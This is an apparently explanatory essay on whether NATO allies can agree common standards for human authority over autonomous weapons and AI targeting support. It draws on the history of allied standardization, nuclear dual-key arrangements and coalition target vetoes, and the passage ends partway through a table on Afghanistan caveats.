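# Whether allied militaries can agree on common standards for AI autonomy

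## What allies would have to agree on

Countries that expect to fight together try to make their forces interoperable, meaning that their troops and equipment can operate together. The members of NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European states, have common standards for ammunition sizes, rail gauges and the words troops use to communicate, among other things, according to NATO's *Standardization* (2022). Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates this work. Some weapons can now find and attack a target with little or no human input, and software can recommend targets faster than a staff of officers could. Allied governments have different rules on which of these tasks they will leave to a machine, while their sensors, networks and weapons increasingly work as one system.

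### One strike under three rules

Suppose three allies hold a stretch of front together. One ally's drone films a column of armoured vehicles and sends the video to a network that the second ally runs. Software on the network classifies the vehicles as hostile and passes their position to the third ally's loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles until it dives at a target. The munition destroys the lead vehicle, and the drone films the wreck. Military planners call this sequence, from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result, a kill chain.

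Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, considers a kill chain shared by three allies with different rules. One ally requires a person to authorize each engagement. Another lets the system engage on its own inside an area that a commander has approved in advance. A third treats the same strike as routine self-defence, which needs no specific authorization. Each country has its own authority threshold, the point in the kill chain at which its rules require a human decision.

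If the ally with the drone has the strict rule, it arguably hasn't broken that rule, since it didn't fire. But it has still helped to kill people in a way that it forbids its own forces. It is also unclear who answers for the strike if the vehicles turn out to be ambulances. Oktenli names three candidates: the state whose weapon struck, the state whose sensors supplied the target, and the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold.

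The case is invented, and Oktenli grants that the problem is "not yet a live crisis". An obvious objection is that a coalition has a commander who can decide. Oktenli answers that militaries buy autonomy to act faster than a commander can, since targeting under NATO doctrine moves through deliberate phases. That is persuasive for a missile attack, where seconds count, but less so for a column of vehicles on a road, which an officer may have several minutes to study. A commander can also decide beforehand how the network should behave. But the commander cannot waive a member government's own rule, so the disagreement remains even when there is plenty of time.

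Before the chain can run, the allies have to agree on technical standards for the format of the video, the message that hands over a target, and the interface through which the munition accepts it. They also need common procedures, meaning doctrine (the shared account of how forces should fight), training and testing. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Interoperability is the Human and Digital Foundation of NATO’s Military Power* (2026) treats technical standards and procedures as inseparable, because people have to turn the data a network passes into decisions. Every year the command runs an exercise called CWIX in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where engineers and operators from different countries connect their command systems to find and fix faults.

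Allies would also have to agree on who must decide before anyone uses force. Oktenli complains that the alliance has standardized the machines but not this authority. That slightly overstates the gap, since NATO's targeting doctrine already has points at which a commander decides. But such procedures route decisions through a headquarters without obliging any government to require that a human make them, or stopping any government from handing them to software.

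### What the machine does and what the person does

The most widely borrowed definitions come from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and in June 2026 the White House ordered a further update. Under the 2023 text, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably meets this definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

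Newer examples are harder to classify. Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest. It later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

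When a person is *on the loop*, the weapon can act by itself, but the person supervises it and can stop it. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and several allied navies use against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it tracks and fires on its own while the crew watches and can order it to hold fire. A person *in the loop* must approve each engagement. Operators of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, largely piloted it themselves and gave up control only for the final dive.

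Allies would have to agree on what "autonomous weapon" means, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also includes weapons under human supervision. Under that definition, a government that renounced "autonomous weapons" would have to remove guns like the Phalanx from its ships, which it probably didn't intend.

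"In the loop" is also open to interpretation. The nearest American category is the semi-autonomous weapon, which may attack individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The operator can therefore choose a formation of tanks and leave the weapon to pick among them. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) excludes general classes, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security gives a case that this exclusion does not settle. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to find cover. An ally that requires approval of each engagement would not allow the drones to hunt the tanks one by one, but an American lawyer could argue either way.

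The United States does not require a person in the loop either. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains can mean assessing the environment and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

AI decision support is a different kind of system that gathers sensor data, identifies likely targets, and recommends or ranks them, but leaves the firing to people. The leading fielded example is the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, a permanent part of the Pentagon's plans.

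Decision-support software raises a question of autonomy even though a human makes the decision to fire. Suppose the software searches ten thousand images and shows an officer forty vehicles, and the officer approves or rejects each one. The software has already determined which vehicles the officer sees, in what order and under what label. If it has labelled a school bus as a troop carrier, the officer will catch the mistake only with enough time and an independent way to check. Without these, the officer's approval still counts in law but may provide little protection against error.

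Directive 3000.09 mostly doesn't address software that helps people choose targets. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, as long as the operator still selects the target. The directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons. Bondar and Mande would extend it to any software that can select and engage targets without an operator, but this would still exclude software whose user does the firing. They also offer a much broader test, any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include Maven and probably a good deal of logistics software.

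In a coalition, an ally can require a human in the loop for every weapon it owns and still fire at targets that another ally's software chose.

### How NATO makes a standard

NATO's directive on standardization documents, AAP-03 (NATO, 2022), provides for standardizing only as far as interoperability requires, and recognizes three levels of standardization. *Compatibility* means that products or procedures can work together under given conditions without unacceptable interactions. *Interchangeability* means that one can replace another, as when one army's ammunition fits another's guns. *Commonality* means that everyone uses the same doctrine, procedures or equipment.

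The levels suit hardware best, but they can also describe how much allies might ask of one another on the authority to approve strikes. Commonality would mean a single approval rule for all allies. Interchangeability would let an officer from one country give the approval that another country's rule requires. Compatibility would let all three allies in the case keep their own rules, provided the network could identify which rule applied to a given strike and hold fire accordingly. Much of the argument about whether allies "agree" on human control does not distinguish between these levels.

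Allies would make these agreements through a STANAG, or NATO standardization agreement. A STANAG can begin with a need identified by heads of government or defence planners, or with a proposal from any interested party. Members have already endorsed the needs that leaders or planners identify and cannot reject them. A proposal must first pass an inquiry, in which members say whether they see the need and have the capacity to meet it. A senior committee then approves a task that specifies the working group, the level of standardization and the criteria for publication. The criteria take into account which members contribute most to the capability.

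The working group must first look for a suitable standard outside NATO, then for an existing NATO standard that it can modify, then for a civil body willing to develop one jointly. It writes its own only if all of these fail. The standard contains the technical or doctrinal content, and the STANAG is a separate, short covering agreement in which members undertake to implement that content, with a list of the actions they should take. NATO also insists on agreed terminology, so a STANAG on human approval would first have to define its terms.

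Then the governments answer. Despite the name, ratification of a STANAG has little in common with ratification of a treaty. Each member studies the cost, its procurement plans and any national limits, and enters one of six responses in an electronic reporting tool:

| Response | Counts towards publication? |
|---|---|
| Ratifying and implementing | Yes |
| Ratifying and implementing, with reservations | Yes |
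| Ratifying, future implementation (no date) | Yes |
| Ratifying, future implementation, with reservations | Yes |
| Not ratifying | No; an abstention, unless the member also objects |
| Not participating | No; an abstention |

An objection within the time limit stops the process and sends the draft back to the committee. If nobody objects and the responses meet the criteria, the NATO Standardization Office asks members to consent by silence and publishes the STANAG unless one of them speaks up within ten working days.

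A member that files a reservation names the parts of a standard that it does not intend to implement, or intends to implement only in part, and its response still counts towards publication. This does little harm to a standard for fuel couplings. But it could defeat the purpose of a standard on human approval, because a government could ratify the document and file a reservation on the one clause that sets out when a person must decide. NATO would then have a published standard that did not change that government's kill chain.

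To implement a STANAG, members write the standard into their own doctrine, training, technical specifications or purchasing. They may add to it, as the UK Ministry of Defence did in its *AAP-47* (2019), a NATO publication with "UK national elements" included. Members then report their own progress. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* says that nations "try to implement" STANAGs in line with their capability timelines and national priorities.

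NATO's rules on ratification and implementation set no penalty for members that fail to comply. A member that finds it cannot do what it promised must update its response, and the responsible committees monitor the reports and may "encourage" members that fall behind. The pressure to comply comes from how NATO uses its standards. It evaluates units against them, and in 2022 it also needed them to certify units for its rapid-response force.

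Equipment standards are partly self-enforcing, because a fuel coupling that does not fit fails visibly the first time a crew tries it. Breaking a rule about who may approve a shot causes no such visible failure. The munition in the opening case hits the vehicle whether or not anyone approved the shot, and an ally watching the video could not tell the difference.

### Other ways to agree

Allies adopt shared doctrine the same way they adopt technical standards, usually under a STANAG. Doctrine shapes how officers expect to work together, but each government still decides what its forces may do.

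Rules of engagement come much closer to addressing authority. They are orders governing when, where and against whom forces may use force, and a coalition can include a requirement for human approval. But the coalition writes them for a particular operation, and governments can attach national caveats, which limit what their own forces may do under coalition command. Rules for a single mission also give manufacturers little reason to design weapons differently.

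A political declaration is easier to obtain than a treaty but requires less, and endorsing one creates no legal duty. The US State Department issued a declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy in November 2023, and the Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states a year later. A treaty creates legal duties and can ban a weapon outright, including for governments that take office long after it is signed. However, it binds only the states that join it, and it provides for inspections only if the negotiators include them.

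Legal force alone is a poor basis for ranking these instruments, because a modest STANAG can change what every air force buys and a solemn declaration can change nothing. An agreement among allies amounts to a common standard only if it changes what a member may field or do, and if the other members can check that it has. A published STANAG doesn't meet the first condition for any member that has entered a reservation on the key clause. A secret national order to keep a human in the loop does change what that country's forces may do, but its allies can't verify it.

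Allies would find a common standard for autonomy hard to verify, because inspecting an aircraft does not show how much control its operator has. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, able to step in while the aircraft runs the whole mission. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts a person in the loop. The operator's role depends on the system's settings and the orders its users follow.

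## Standard ammunition, tanks and data links, 1947 to 1990

Ammunition should have been far easier to standardize than human control of a weapon, because anyone can check whether a cartridge fits a rifle. The Western allies began trying in the late 1940s, and over the next four decades they came to share fuels, some ammunition and a radio network for exchanging data. But as late as 1978 they had no major weapon that all of them used.

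### The first programmes

The United States, Britain and Canada first sought common standards for their armies, which had worked closely together in the Second World War. In 1947 they drew up a "Plan to Effect Standardization", according to ABCA's *American, British, Canadian, Australian, & New Zealand Armies' Program* (2006). Time magazine reported that an American mission nicknamed "Nuts & Bolts" went to Britain to recommend common designs for important weapons, which the allies had not fully achieved even during the war. The three governments later announced that their arrangements would leave "no material or technical obstacles" to full cooperation. Australia joined in 1964, New Zealand became an associate a year later, and the programme became known as ABCA, from the initials of its four full members.

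NATO, founded in 1949, says it opened its own standardization office in London in January 1951. By the 1970s it was called the Military Agency for Standardization. The General Accounting Office (1978), the US Congress's auditor, explained in *Standardization in NATO* that the agency dealt with existing equipment, doctrine and logistics, while a separate conference of armaments directors coordinated new weapons. Both bodies could propose common equipment, but each government decided what to buy.

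In November 1949 NATO's defence ministers agreed that no European member should attempt a complete military of its own. Each would contribute what suited its geography, economy and population. *U.S./European Economic Cooperation in Military and Civil Technology* (Thomas Callaghan, 1974), a study for the US State Department, compared this plan with what followed. American military aid gave the early alliance a lot of common equipment, but once European industry had recovered, its companies competed with one another and with American ones. A retired French general recalled that NATO had two kinds of jeep in 1949 and six by 1961.

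### The rifle cartridge

Infantry ammunition looked like a promising place to start. If all allied rifles fired the same cartridge, a unit that ran short could use an ally's supplies, and each country could still build its own rifle.

Choosing the cartridge was difficult because a more powerful one carries farther and hits harder, but its recoil makes a light rifle hard to control in automatic fire. Britain wanted less power, so it designed a .280-inch (7 mm) cartridge for a new rifle, the EM-2, which it hoped could replace both its standard rifle and its submachine guns, according to the arms researcher Jack Dutschke. The American candidate, the T65, was a more compact version of the US Army's older .30-06 round. It had 40 percent more muzzle energy than the British cartridge because conservatives in the American military refused to give up the older round's range and stopping power, according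 to War on the Rocks.

Britain entered the EM-2 rifle in NATO trials in 1950. American officers judged its .280 cartridge too weak and insisted on .30 inch, although a US Army test board had recommended developing the British round further. After a shooting contest between the British and American rifles, the Americans still thought the .280 underpowered and the British still thought the American round uncontrollable in automatic fire, according to The National Interest's *This British Rifle Lost to an American Rifle in a Shoot-Out*. More shooting would probably not have settled the disagreement, because trials can measure recoil and energy but can't determine how much range an army should give up for better control.

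The stalemate lasted from 1949 to 1954 and left the other allies waiting to learn which ammunition to adopt. In 1951 Britain adopted the .280 and the EM-2 on its own. According to Gunsopedia's *280 British*, the United States went ahead with the T65 regardless, and Winston Churchill, prime minister again, dropped the British weapons for the sake of a common NATO cartridge. The T65 became the 7.62 mm NATO round.

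The Americans soon ran into the problem the British had described. Their new rifle, the M14, recoiled too hard to control in automatic fire, and it left active service after less than a decade. For the war in Vietnam, the United States adopted the M16, which fires a much smaller 5.56 mm cartridge. GAO pointed out that the United States, which had insisted on the 7.62 mm standard, was the first member to depart from it. Allies with 7.62 mm rifles could no longer share rifle ammunition with the largest army in the alliance.

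The M14's troubles show that the 7.62 mm round was too powerful for an automatic rifle. Admirers of the .280 also treat them as proof that Britain had the better cartridge, but the Americans might have abandoned the .280 for 5.56 mm too. The 7.62 mm standard survived in machine guns, which are heavier and easier to control, and GAO still listed 7.62 mm machine guns among the alliance's shared weapons in 1978.

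By then NATO was holding a competition to choose a second calibre, and possibly a common rifle, for the years after 1980. France and Denmark needed rifles before the competition would end, so France went ahead with its own design and Denmark rented rifles from West Germany. The United States entered its 5.56 mm cartridge and already had a large stock of M16s that fired it. GAO observed that if NATO chose another size, the US Army would have to decide whether to discard those rifles.

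NATO eventually made 5.56 mm a standard. It may well have been the best candidate, but every other ally also knew that the Americans might again ignore a standard they had not chosen. The United States had twice chosen a cartridge for itself, and both times NATO adopted its choice as the standard. The smaller allies got a common cartridge, but they had to re-equip when American preferences changed.

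### A tank for two armies

In 1963 the United States and West Germany agreed to develop a tank together, the MBT-70. They wanted a fast, heavily armoured vehicle that would protect its crew from nuclear radiation, according to the Defense Systems Management College's *Lessons Learned M1 Abrams Tank System* (1982). The design included an anti-aircraft cannon and a 152 mm gun that could also launch missiles. Engineers struggled to make these new systems work, and the price rose to roughly a million dollars a tank, five times the first estimate, according to Defense Media Network. The college puts the price at $850,000. Maya Carlin, in *MBT-70*, puts the total cost of fourteen pilot vehicles at more than $303 million.

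The joint programme ended in December 1969, and West Germany then built the Leopard 2. The US Army tried to save the design with a cheaper version, the XM-803, meant to cost no more than $600,000. Congress cancelled it in December 1971 as too complex and expensive.

The college named economics, national pride and differing national requirements as obstacles to past American tank collaboration. GAO explained that differing requirements can raise costs because a joint project has to satisfy each army's preferences, so the result may be more complicated than any one country wanted. The Netherlands left a British, German and Italian aircraft project for this reason. The MBT-70 seems to fit the pattern, but collaboration can't fully explain its problems, because Congress also found the XM-803, an American project, too complicated.

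France and Germany also failed to build a common tank, in 1957–63 and again in 1977–83, as did Britain and Germany in 1971–77. Some of the disagreements were about geography and tactics. French officers wanted a light, mobile tank that could meet threats from several directions and travel on French railways and bridges. German officers expected a massed armoured attack and wanted more firepower, which meant a heavier vehicle.

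### What duplication cost

By 1974, twelve allied armies had 31 types of anti-tank weapon between them, by Callaghan's count. The tactical air force that Belgium, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany shared flew eleven types of combat aircraft on five kinds of mission. Callaghan tried to put a price on all this duplication and arrived at more than $10 billion a year, from three separate estimates:

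| Spending | Callaghan's assumption | Annual waste |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | All of Europe's $2.6 billion duplicated American work | $2.6 billion |
| Procurement | The allies lost 10 percent of $12 billion in American spending and 25 percent of $7 billion in European spending | $2.95 billion |
| Supply and maintenance | The allies lost 10 percent of the $4 billion direct cost of US troops in Europe and 15 percent of Europe's $35 billion spending on conventional forces | $5.65 billion |
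| Total | | $11.2 billion |

For research, Callaghan counted the smaller sum as waste when two parties paid for essentially the same thing. The procurement figure reflects the added cost of short production runs. When the US Air Force halved F-15 fighter production from twelve a month to six, for example, the price of each aircraft rose from $8.5 million to about $11 million. Callaghan called the procurement figure a "crude estimate" but thought better data would raise the total, perhaps to $15 billion or $20 billion.

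The largest part of the estimate is also the weakest. Nearly half of the total comes from the assumption that Europe wasted 15 percent of its conventional spending on separate supply systems, and Callaghan had no data from which to derive that percentage. At 5 percent, the total would fall to $7.7 billion. The research figure is also doubtful, because it counts every dollar of European research as waste. The US Air Force preferred to attack from high altitude and the Royal Air Force from very low altitude, and Callaghan accepted that both requirements might be valid and that two complementary aircraft could make the alliance stronger.

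GAO reviewed the published estimates of savings from common weapons, which ran from $6 billion to $11 billion a year. It called the savings "speculative" because nobody in the United States or Europe had done a detailed analysis of real data. It accepted that common weapons would save money, but only in the distant future.

The military case for standardization didn't depend on these sums. The commander of British air forces in Germany told a parliamentary committee that if aircraft could land at any allied airfield, rearm and take off again, the force could do 200 to 300 percent more. The figure was a judgement rather than a measurement, but the weakness was real, because most allied aircraft could count on full service only at their home bases.

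A 1974 Senate amendment required the Secretary of Defense to assess what the lack of standardization cost and to propose remedies. A stronger law in July 1976 made it US policy that equipment for American forces in Europe should be "standardized or at least interoperable" with that of other NATO members, and let the Secretary waive the rules that favoured American suppliers. The law applied only "to the maximum feasible extent", which left plenty of room for inaction. GAO urged Congress to go further and restrict money for weapons that were not interoperable enough, but the Department of Defense did not accept GAO's recommendations.

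In a nonbinding provision reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 2457*, Congress also expressed the view that weapons for NATO should meet a common requirement, starting from a common definition of the threat. It added that a "two-way street" in arms purchases could work only if European countries acted together. Agreeing on the threat is important because armies that disagree about it will probably disagree about the weapon, and the tank projects had struggled with this step.

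### From a common tank to a common gun

The US Army tested a German Leopard against its own new tank, the XM-1, which later became the M1 Abrams. The testers found the two about equal in mobility and firepower and the American tank better protected. They thought this was probably because German engineers had redesigned the armour hastily to meet American requirements. Army officials who worked on the XM-1, however, told a separate GAO report's investigators that the Leopard had failed most of the requirements, could not arrive on schedule and would cost about $50,000 more per tank. As with the rifle cartridge, each side found evidence in a joint trial for the choice it already preferred.

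The two countries had more success with the gun. The XM-1 was due to enter service with a 105 mm gun, but in 1977 the United States agreed to consider the 120 mm calibre that the main European armies favoured. It eventually chose a German-designed gun for an improved version of the tank, with production planned for August 1985. Unlike buying the Leopard from Germany, adopting this gun allowed the Army to build its own tank in American factories.

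A common calibre did not guarantee common ammunition, however. Britain was also developing a 120 mm gun, but its barrel was rifled (cut with spiral grooves that spin the shell) while the German gun had a smooth bore, so neither could use the other's ammunition. The allies handled artillery more carefully. Britain, France, West Germany and the United States agreed on the internal ballistics of 155 mm ammunition (how the charge drives the shell along the barrel). In 1976 NATO also published lists of the national types of ammunition that armies could interchange, with common markings so soldiers could recognize them.

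### Fuel and data links

Fuel was one of NATO's clearer successes in standardization. By 1978 the allies had largely settled on common fuels for ground vehicles and agreed on a standard fuel for warships. A country that adopted these fuels could draw on its allies' stocks without closing a tank factory or changing its tactics.

Even so, Callaghan found that a common fuel was not enough to refuel an ally's aircraft, because NATO had not standardized the nozzles and pumping equipment. NATO later chose a new emergency fuel for land-based aircraft that was close to airline fuel and so would be easier to find in a crisis. Most American-designed military aircraft could not run on it, and some estimates put the cost of modifying the US Air Force's fleet as high as $340 million. The United States, which had the most aircraft, would therefore have borne much of the cost of the new standard.

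A tactical data link is a radio network through which computers on aircraft, ships and ground stations exchange data, such as an aircraft's position and identity, in a fixed message format. NATO had several before the 1980s. Link 11 connected ships, aircraft and shore stations, and Link 14 sent data more slowly between ships and to shore. Planners cancelled Links 12, 13 and 15. Some of the older links depended on a control station, so losing that station could disable the network.

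Link 16 avoids this weakness by dividing each second into 128 time slots and assigning them to the participants in advance. Each participant transmits in its own slots and listens during the others, and the network keeps working if any one of them drops out. The radios also jump between frequencies, which makes them hard to jam. *The Role of Standards in Fostering Capability Evolution* (Schmid, Triezenberg and colleagues, 2022), a study from the RAND research organization, traces the idea behind Link 16 to Gordon Welchman, who worked on it in the late 1960s with engineers at MITRE, an American non-profit company.

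The United States paid for the early development. The first terminals weighed about 600 pounds, so the only aircraft that carried them was the AWACS, a large radar plane. In 1987 NATO bought terminals for its own AWACS aircraft and endorsed a formal requirement for a common, jam-resistant link. A programme to build terminals small enough for fighters began the same year, and its international office came to include France, Germany, Italy and Spain as well as the United States. The European governments helped develop the equipment rather than just buying an American product.

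Each new participant also made the network more useful to the others, because everyone could see what its sensors detected. In a US Air Force exercise in the mid-1990s with more than 12,000 sorties, F-15s with Link 16 outperformed F-15s with only voice radio by a factor of 2.6. All the fighters were American, so the exercise measured the value of the link and not of sharing it with allies, but the result helps explain why other air forces wanted to join. By 2024 more than 60 countries had adopted Link 16 or were doing so, according to MITRE's *Link 16 Interoperability* (2024).

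Allies with Link 16 radios may still be unable to exchange every message. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, communication problems arose because services and aircraft types had implemented the message standard differently. The standard's managers then removed ambiguities from their guidance. Implementation still varies across NATO, and some countries use only part of what Link 16 offers, according to Shephard Media's *Widespread use, but Link 16 integration challenges remain*.

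Military radio was sometimes harder to standardize. The four ABCA countries worked on MALLARD, a common communications system for their field armies, until it was cancelled in favour of one that served only the American forces. Between 1977 and 1985, seven NATO countries planned to introduce six new battlefield communications systems that could barely work with one another. By the time anyone tried to coordinate them, the governments had spent too much on their own designs to start again, so they planned to connect the systems with interface devices. Link 16 probably benefited from better timing, since NATO stated its common requirement before most allied fighters had a link of this kind.

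### Why some standards lasted

A large sponsor helped a standard succeed but did not guarantee it. The United States stayed with Link 16 but abandoned the MBT-70, MALLARD and the 7.62 mm rifle round after backing them. A large sponsor can pay for the first version of a standard and buy enough equipment to make joining worthwhile. It can also leave more easily than its smaller allies, who may have re-equipped to match it.

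Shared testing worked best when the allies already agreed on what counted as a pass. From late 1975, NATO air forces loaded one another's bombs and missiles onto their aircraft to see which combinations worked. For the United States, this could mean certifying seven foreign munitions on ten types of aircraft, at a cost of at least $10.5 million. Whether a bomb fits and releases safely doesn't depend on the country, unlike the best weight for a tank.

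Clear interfaces also mattered because a fuel specification or message format sets only what must pass between two pieces of equipment, leaving each country free to design the equipment itself. This freedom also protected jobs. Robert Dean (1978), in *The Future of Collaborative Weapons Acquisition*, found that Britain, France and West Germany collaborated on weapons largely to preserve their own arms industries, employment and export markets. GAO thought that dependence on exports might be the largest obstacle, because a country needs something different to sell. It suggested that this was why France, a major exporter, supported interoperability but was less enthusiastic about common weapons.

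Canada went further in standardizing with the United States. According to Callaghan, nearly 90 percent of the two countries' equipment was standardized by 1974, after decades of buying from each other under a common defence market. To get there, Canada had accepted a continuing role as a subcontractor or a maker of minor systems, which Callaghan thought Europe would never do.

Governments were just as reluctant to give up authority. GAO concluded that full standardization would need a NATO body with the power to plan and direct it, and doubted that all members were ready for one. The Defense Systems Management College advised that American agreements with allies should not "jeopardize the national sovereignty of the United States".

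Link 16 avoided this problem by leaving important decisions outside the standard. As Schmid and colleagues note, it transmits whether an aircraft has been judged friendly or hostile but does not make that judgment. A fighter pilot can therefore receive a "hostile" label from an ally's radar aircraft even if the two governments have not agreed on how much evidence the label requires or who may order the pilot to fire.

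## Who may order or veto force in an alliance, 1957 to 2014

Since the late 1950s, when the United States began giving nuclear missiles to other countries' troops, allies have had to settle who may order a weapon to be fired. Their arrangements have included dual-key launch systems and promises to consult before firing, but only some of the arrangements could stop a weapon from being used.

### Two keys for one missile

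In March 1957, at a conference in Bermuda, President Dwight Eisenhower and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan agreed in principle to station Thor, an American nuclear missile, in England. American officials wanted US servicemen to man the launch sites, which was politically awkward in Britain, according to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*. But the McMahon Act, an American law of 1946, barred the United States from giving up control of the warheads. Twigg and Scott (2000) describe command and control as a principal concern of the long negotiations that followed. The two governments signed an agreement in February 1958, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

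From August 1958 the Americans deployed 60 Thor missiles in Britain for 20 Royal Air Force (RAF) squadrons to operate. British crews manned the missiles and American personnel maintained the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This Week in History*. A nuclear launch needed a British officer's key to start the missile and an American officer's key to arm the warhead. Either government could therefore prevent a nuclear strike by telling its officer not to turn the key, without relying on the other's word.

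Elsewhere in Europe, little more than guards kept allied troops from using the American warheads they worked near. In June 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, laid out a crash programme to fit these weapons with permissive action links, in the Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962). A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Like the Thor keys, the link was a physical control, but it secured only American consent, because the Americans held the codes.

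### The fleet that never sailed

The European allies wanted some control over the American nuclear weapons committed to NATO, and a guarantee that Washington would not withdraw them on its own, according to The Press' *Nuclear Arms* (1962). To address these concerns, American officials were proposing a Multilateral Force by 1963. It would have 25 surface ships with 200 Polaris missiles, jointly owned by the participating countries. Each ship would have a crew from several countries, so that no government could take control of a ship and its missiles alone.

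Mixed crews left open the question of who could order a launch. The United States intended to keep a veto, so the Europeans would help pay for missiles they could not fire without American permission. Giving up the veto would have brought West Germany closer to having nuclear weapons, a prospect that alarmed the Soviet Union and several allies. France rejected the plan, Britain proposed a different force, and President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing for the original plan at the end of 1964.

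### A promise to consult

The allies had meanwhile agreed on something more modest, a set of guidelines on nuclear policy. In April 1962 Dirk Stikker, NATO's secretary general, submitted a report on defence policy that dealt largely with the control and sharing of nuclear forces. The foreign and defence ministers discussed it in Athens that May, and the resulting guidelines were the alliance's first initiative to create consensus on the subject, according to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group*.

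Under the Athens guidelines, the United States and Britain assured their allies that nuclear weapons would be available for their defence and promised to share information about them. They also promised to consult their allies before using the weapons in response to a conventional or smaller-scale nuclear attack. Nobody expected there to be time for consultation if the Soviet Union launched an unmistakable nuclear attack. The Americans and British extended the promise to nuclear use anywhere in the world, but only "if time permits". NATO had insisted in its reports since 1951 that consultation is effective only if it takes place in time, so the ministers knew this was a large exception.

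Stikker also suggested that a smaller group of members might exercise political control over these weapons, but found little interest. NATO created such a group, the Nuclear Planning Group, only after the Multilateral Force had failed. *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués* dates the first communiqué by the group's ministers to 6 April 1967. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy had permanent seats, and other members rotated through three more. A memorandum that US Secretary of State William Rogers forwarded some time after 1968 describes a European effort within the group to draft guidelines on using nuclear weapons. It also records differences between European and American views on the purpose of tactical nuclear weapons, which have a shorter range and are meant for the battlefield.

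The group gave the allies a regular procedure for influencing plans before a crisis, but no vote on a launch.

| Arrangement | Kind of consent | What an ally could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Thor's two keys | Physical | Britain or the United States could each prevent a nuclear launch |
| Permissive action links | Physical, American only | Allied troops could not use a weapon without an American code |
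| Nuclear Planning Group | Procedural | Members could object to plans and guidelines, but could not block a launch |
| Athens guidelines | Promise to consult | Nothing, if Washington or London decided that there was no time |

France never joined the group and still keeps its authority separate. *AJP-3.3*, NATO's doctrine for air operations, allows the alliance's top commander to task nuclear-capable aircraft directly, but France has entered a reservation that it will not implement this provision.

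### Kosovo, 1999

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its campaign against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The North Atlantic Council, where any of the 19 members could block a decision, approved broad phases of the bombing instead of individual targets. In September, Dana Priest reported in the Washington Post that the leaders of the main contributors, the United States, Britain and France, all wanted to review targets where a strike might cause high casualties or affect many civilians, such as the electrical grid. French President Jacques Chirac also wanted to review targets in Montenegro, and Britain wanted a veto over targets for American B-52 bombers flying from Britain.

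These vetoes came from bargaining power rather than from any NATO rule. Britain did not own the bombers but could refuse to let them use its runways, so its claim resembled its position with Thor. Chirac later took public credit for the bridges left standing in Belgrade.

Allies could veto only the missions planned through NATO. The United States planned missions by its stealth aircraft and cruise missiles in a separate, American-only channel. In its report to Congress on the war, the Pentagon acknowledged that running parallel American and NATO command structures had complicated planning and unity of command. The French defence ministry complained that the Americans had conducted part of the war outside NATO's procedures. Washington saw the separate channel as a way to protect secret technology and save time. As a result of the split, an ally could veto a target in the NATO channel without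 knowing what the Americans were planning in theirs.

A dispute at the end of the war tested whether a NATO commander could give an order to another country's general. About 200 Russian troops drove from Bosnia and reached the airfield at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, before NATO's main force. General Wesley Clark, the American serving as NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, ordered Lieutenant General Michael Jackson to block the runways so that Russia could not fly in reinforcements. Jackson, the British commander of the Kosovo force, refused, telling Clark he was not going to start the Third World War for him.

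Clark was Jackson's superior in the NATO chain of command, but Jackson also answered to London. Both men called their capitals. London supported Jackson, and Washington did not insist on Clark's order. They had time to resolve the dispute by telephone because the Russians on the ground were waiting too. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria denied Russian transport aircraft the use of their airspace, so the reinforcements did not come and the runways stayed open.

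### Why some troops in Afghanistan could do more than others

NATO took command of the International Security Assistance Force in Afghanistan in 2003, and national caveats soon became one of the alliance's worst internal disputes. Some governments confined their troops to one region, barred them from offensive operations, or made their officers consult their capitals before a risky mission. Senior NATO officers estimated that there were between 50 and 80 known restrictions. Others were unwritten, and a commander might discover them only when a unit declined a task.

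In *Comparing Caveats*, the political scientists Saideman and Auerswald asked why some governments restricted their troops much more than others. They interviewed about 85 senior officials and officers and compared Canada, France and Germany up to 2009. They expected coalition governments to impose tighter caveats because the least enthusiastic party can demand conditions in return for its support, and removing a condition later means reopening the bargain. A president or the leader of a single-party government can decide alone, so the restrictions depend more on that leader, or on whoever the leader trusts with the decision.

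They checked this expectation against the 16 countries with about 500 or more troops in Afghanistan at the end of 2009. They rated each country's caveats mainly by the limits on where its troops could operate and on offensive action.

| Government | Tight | Medium | Loose | Medium, then loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | Denmark | |
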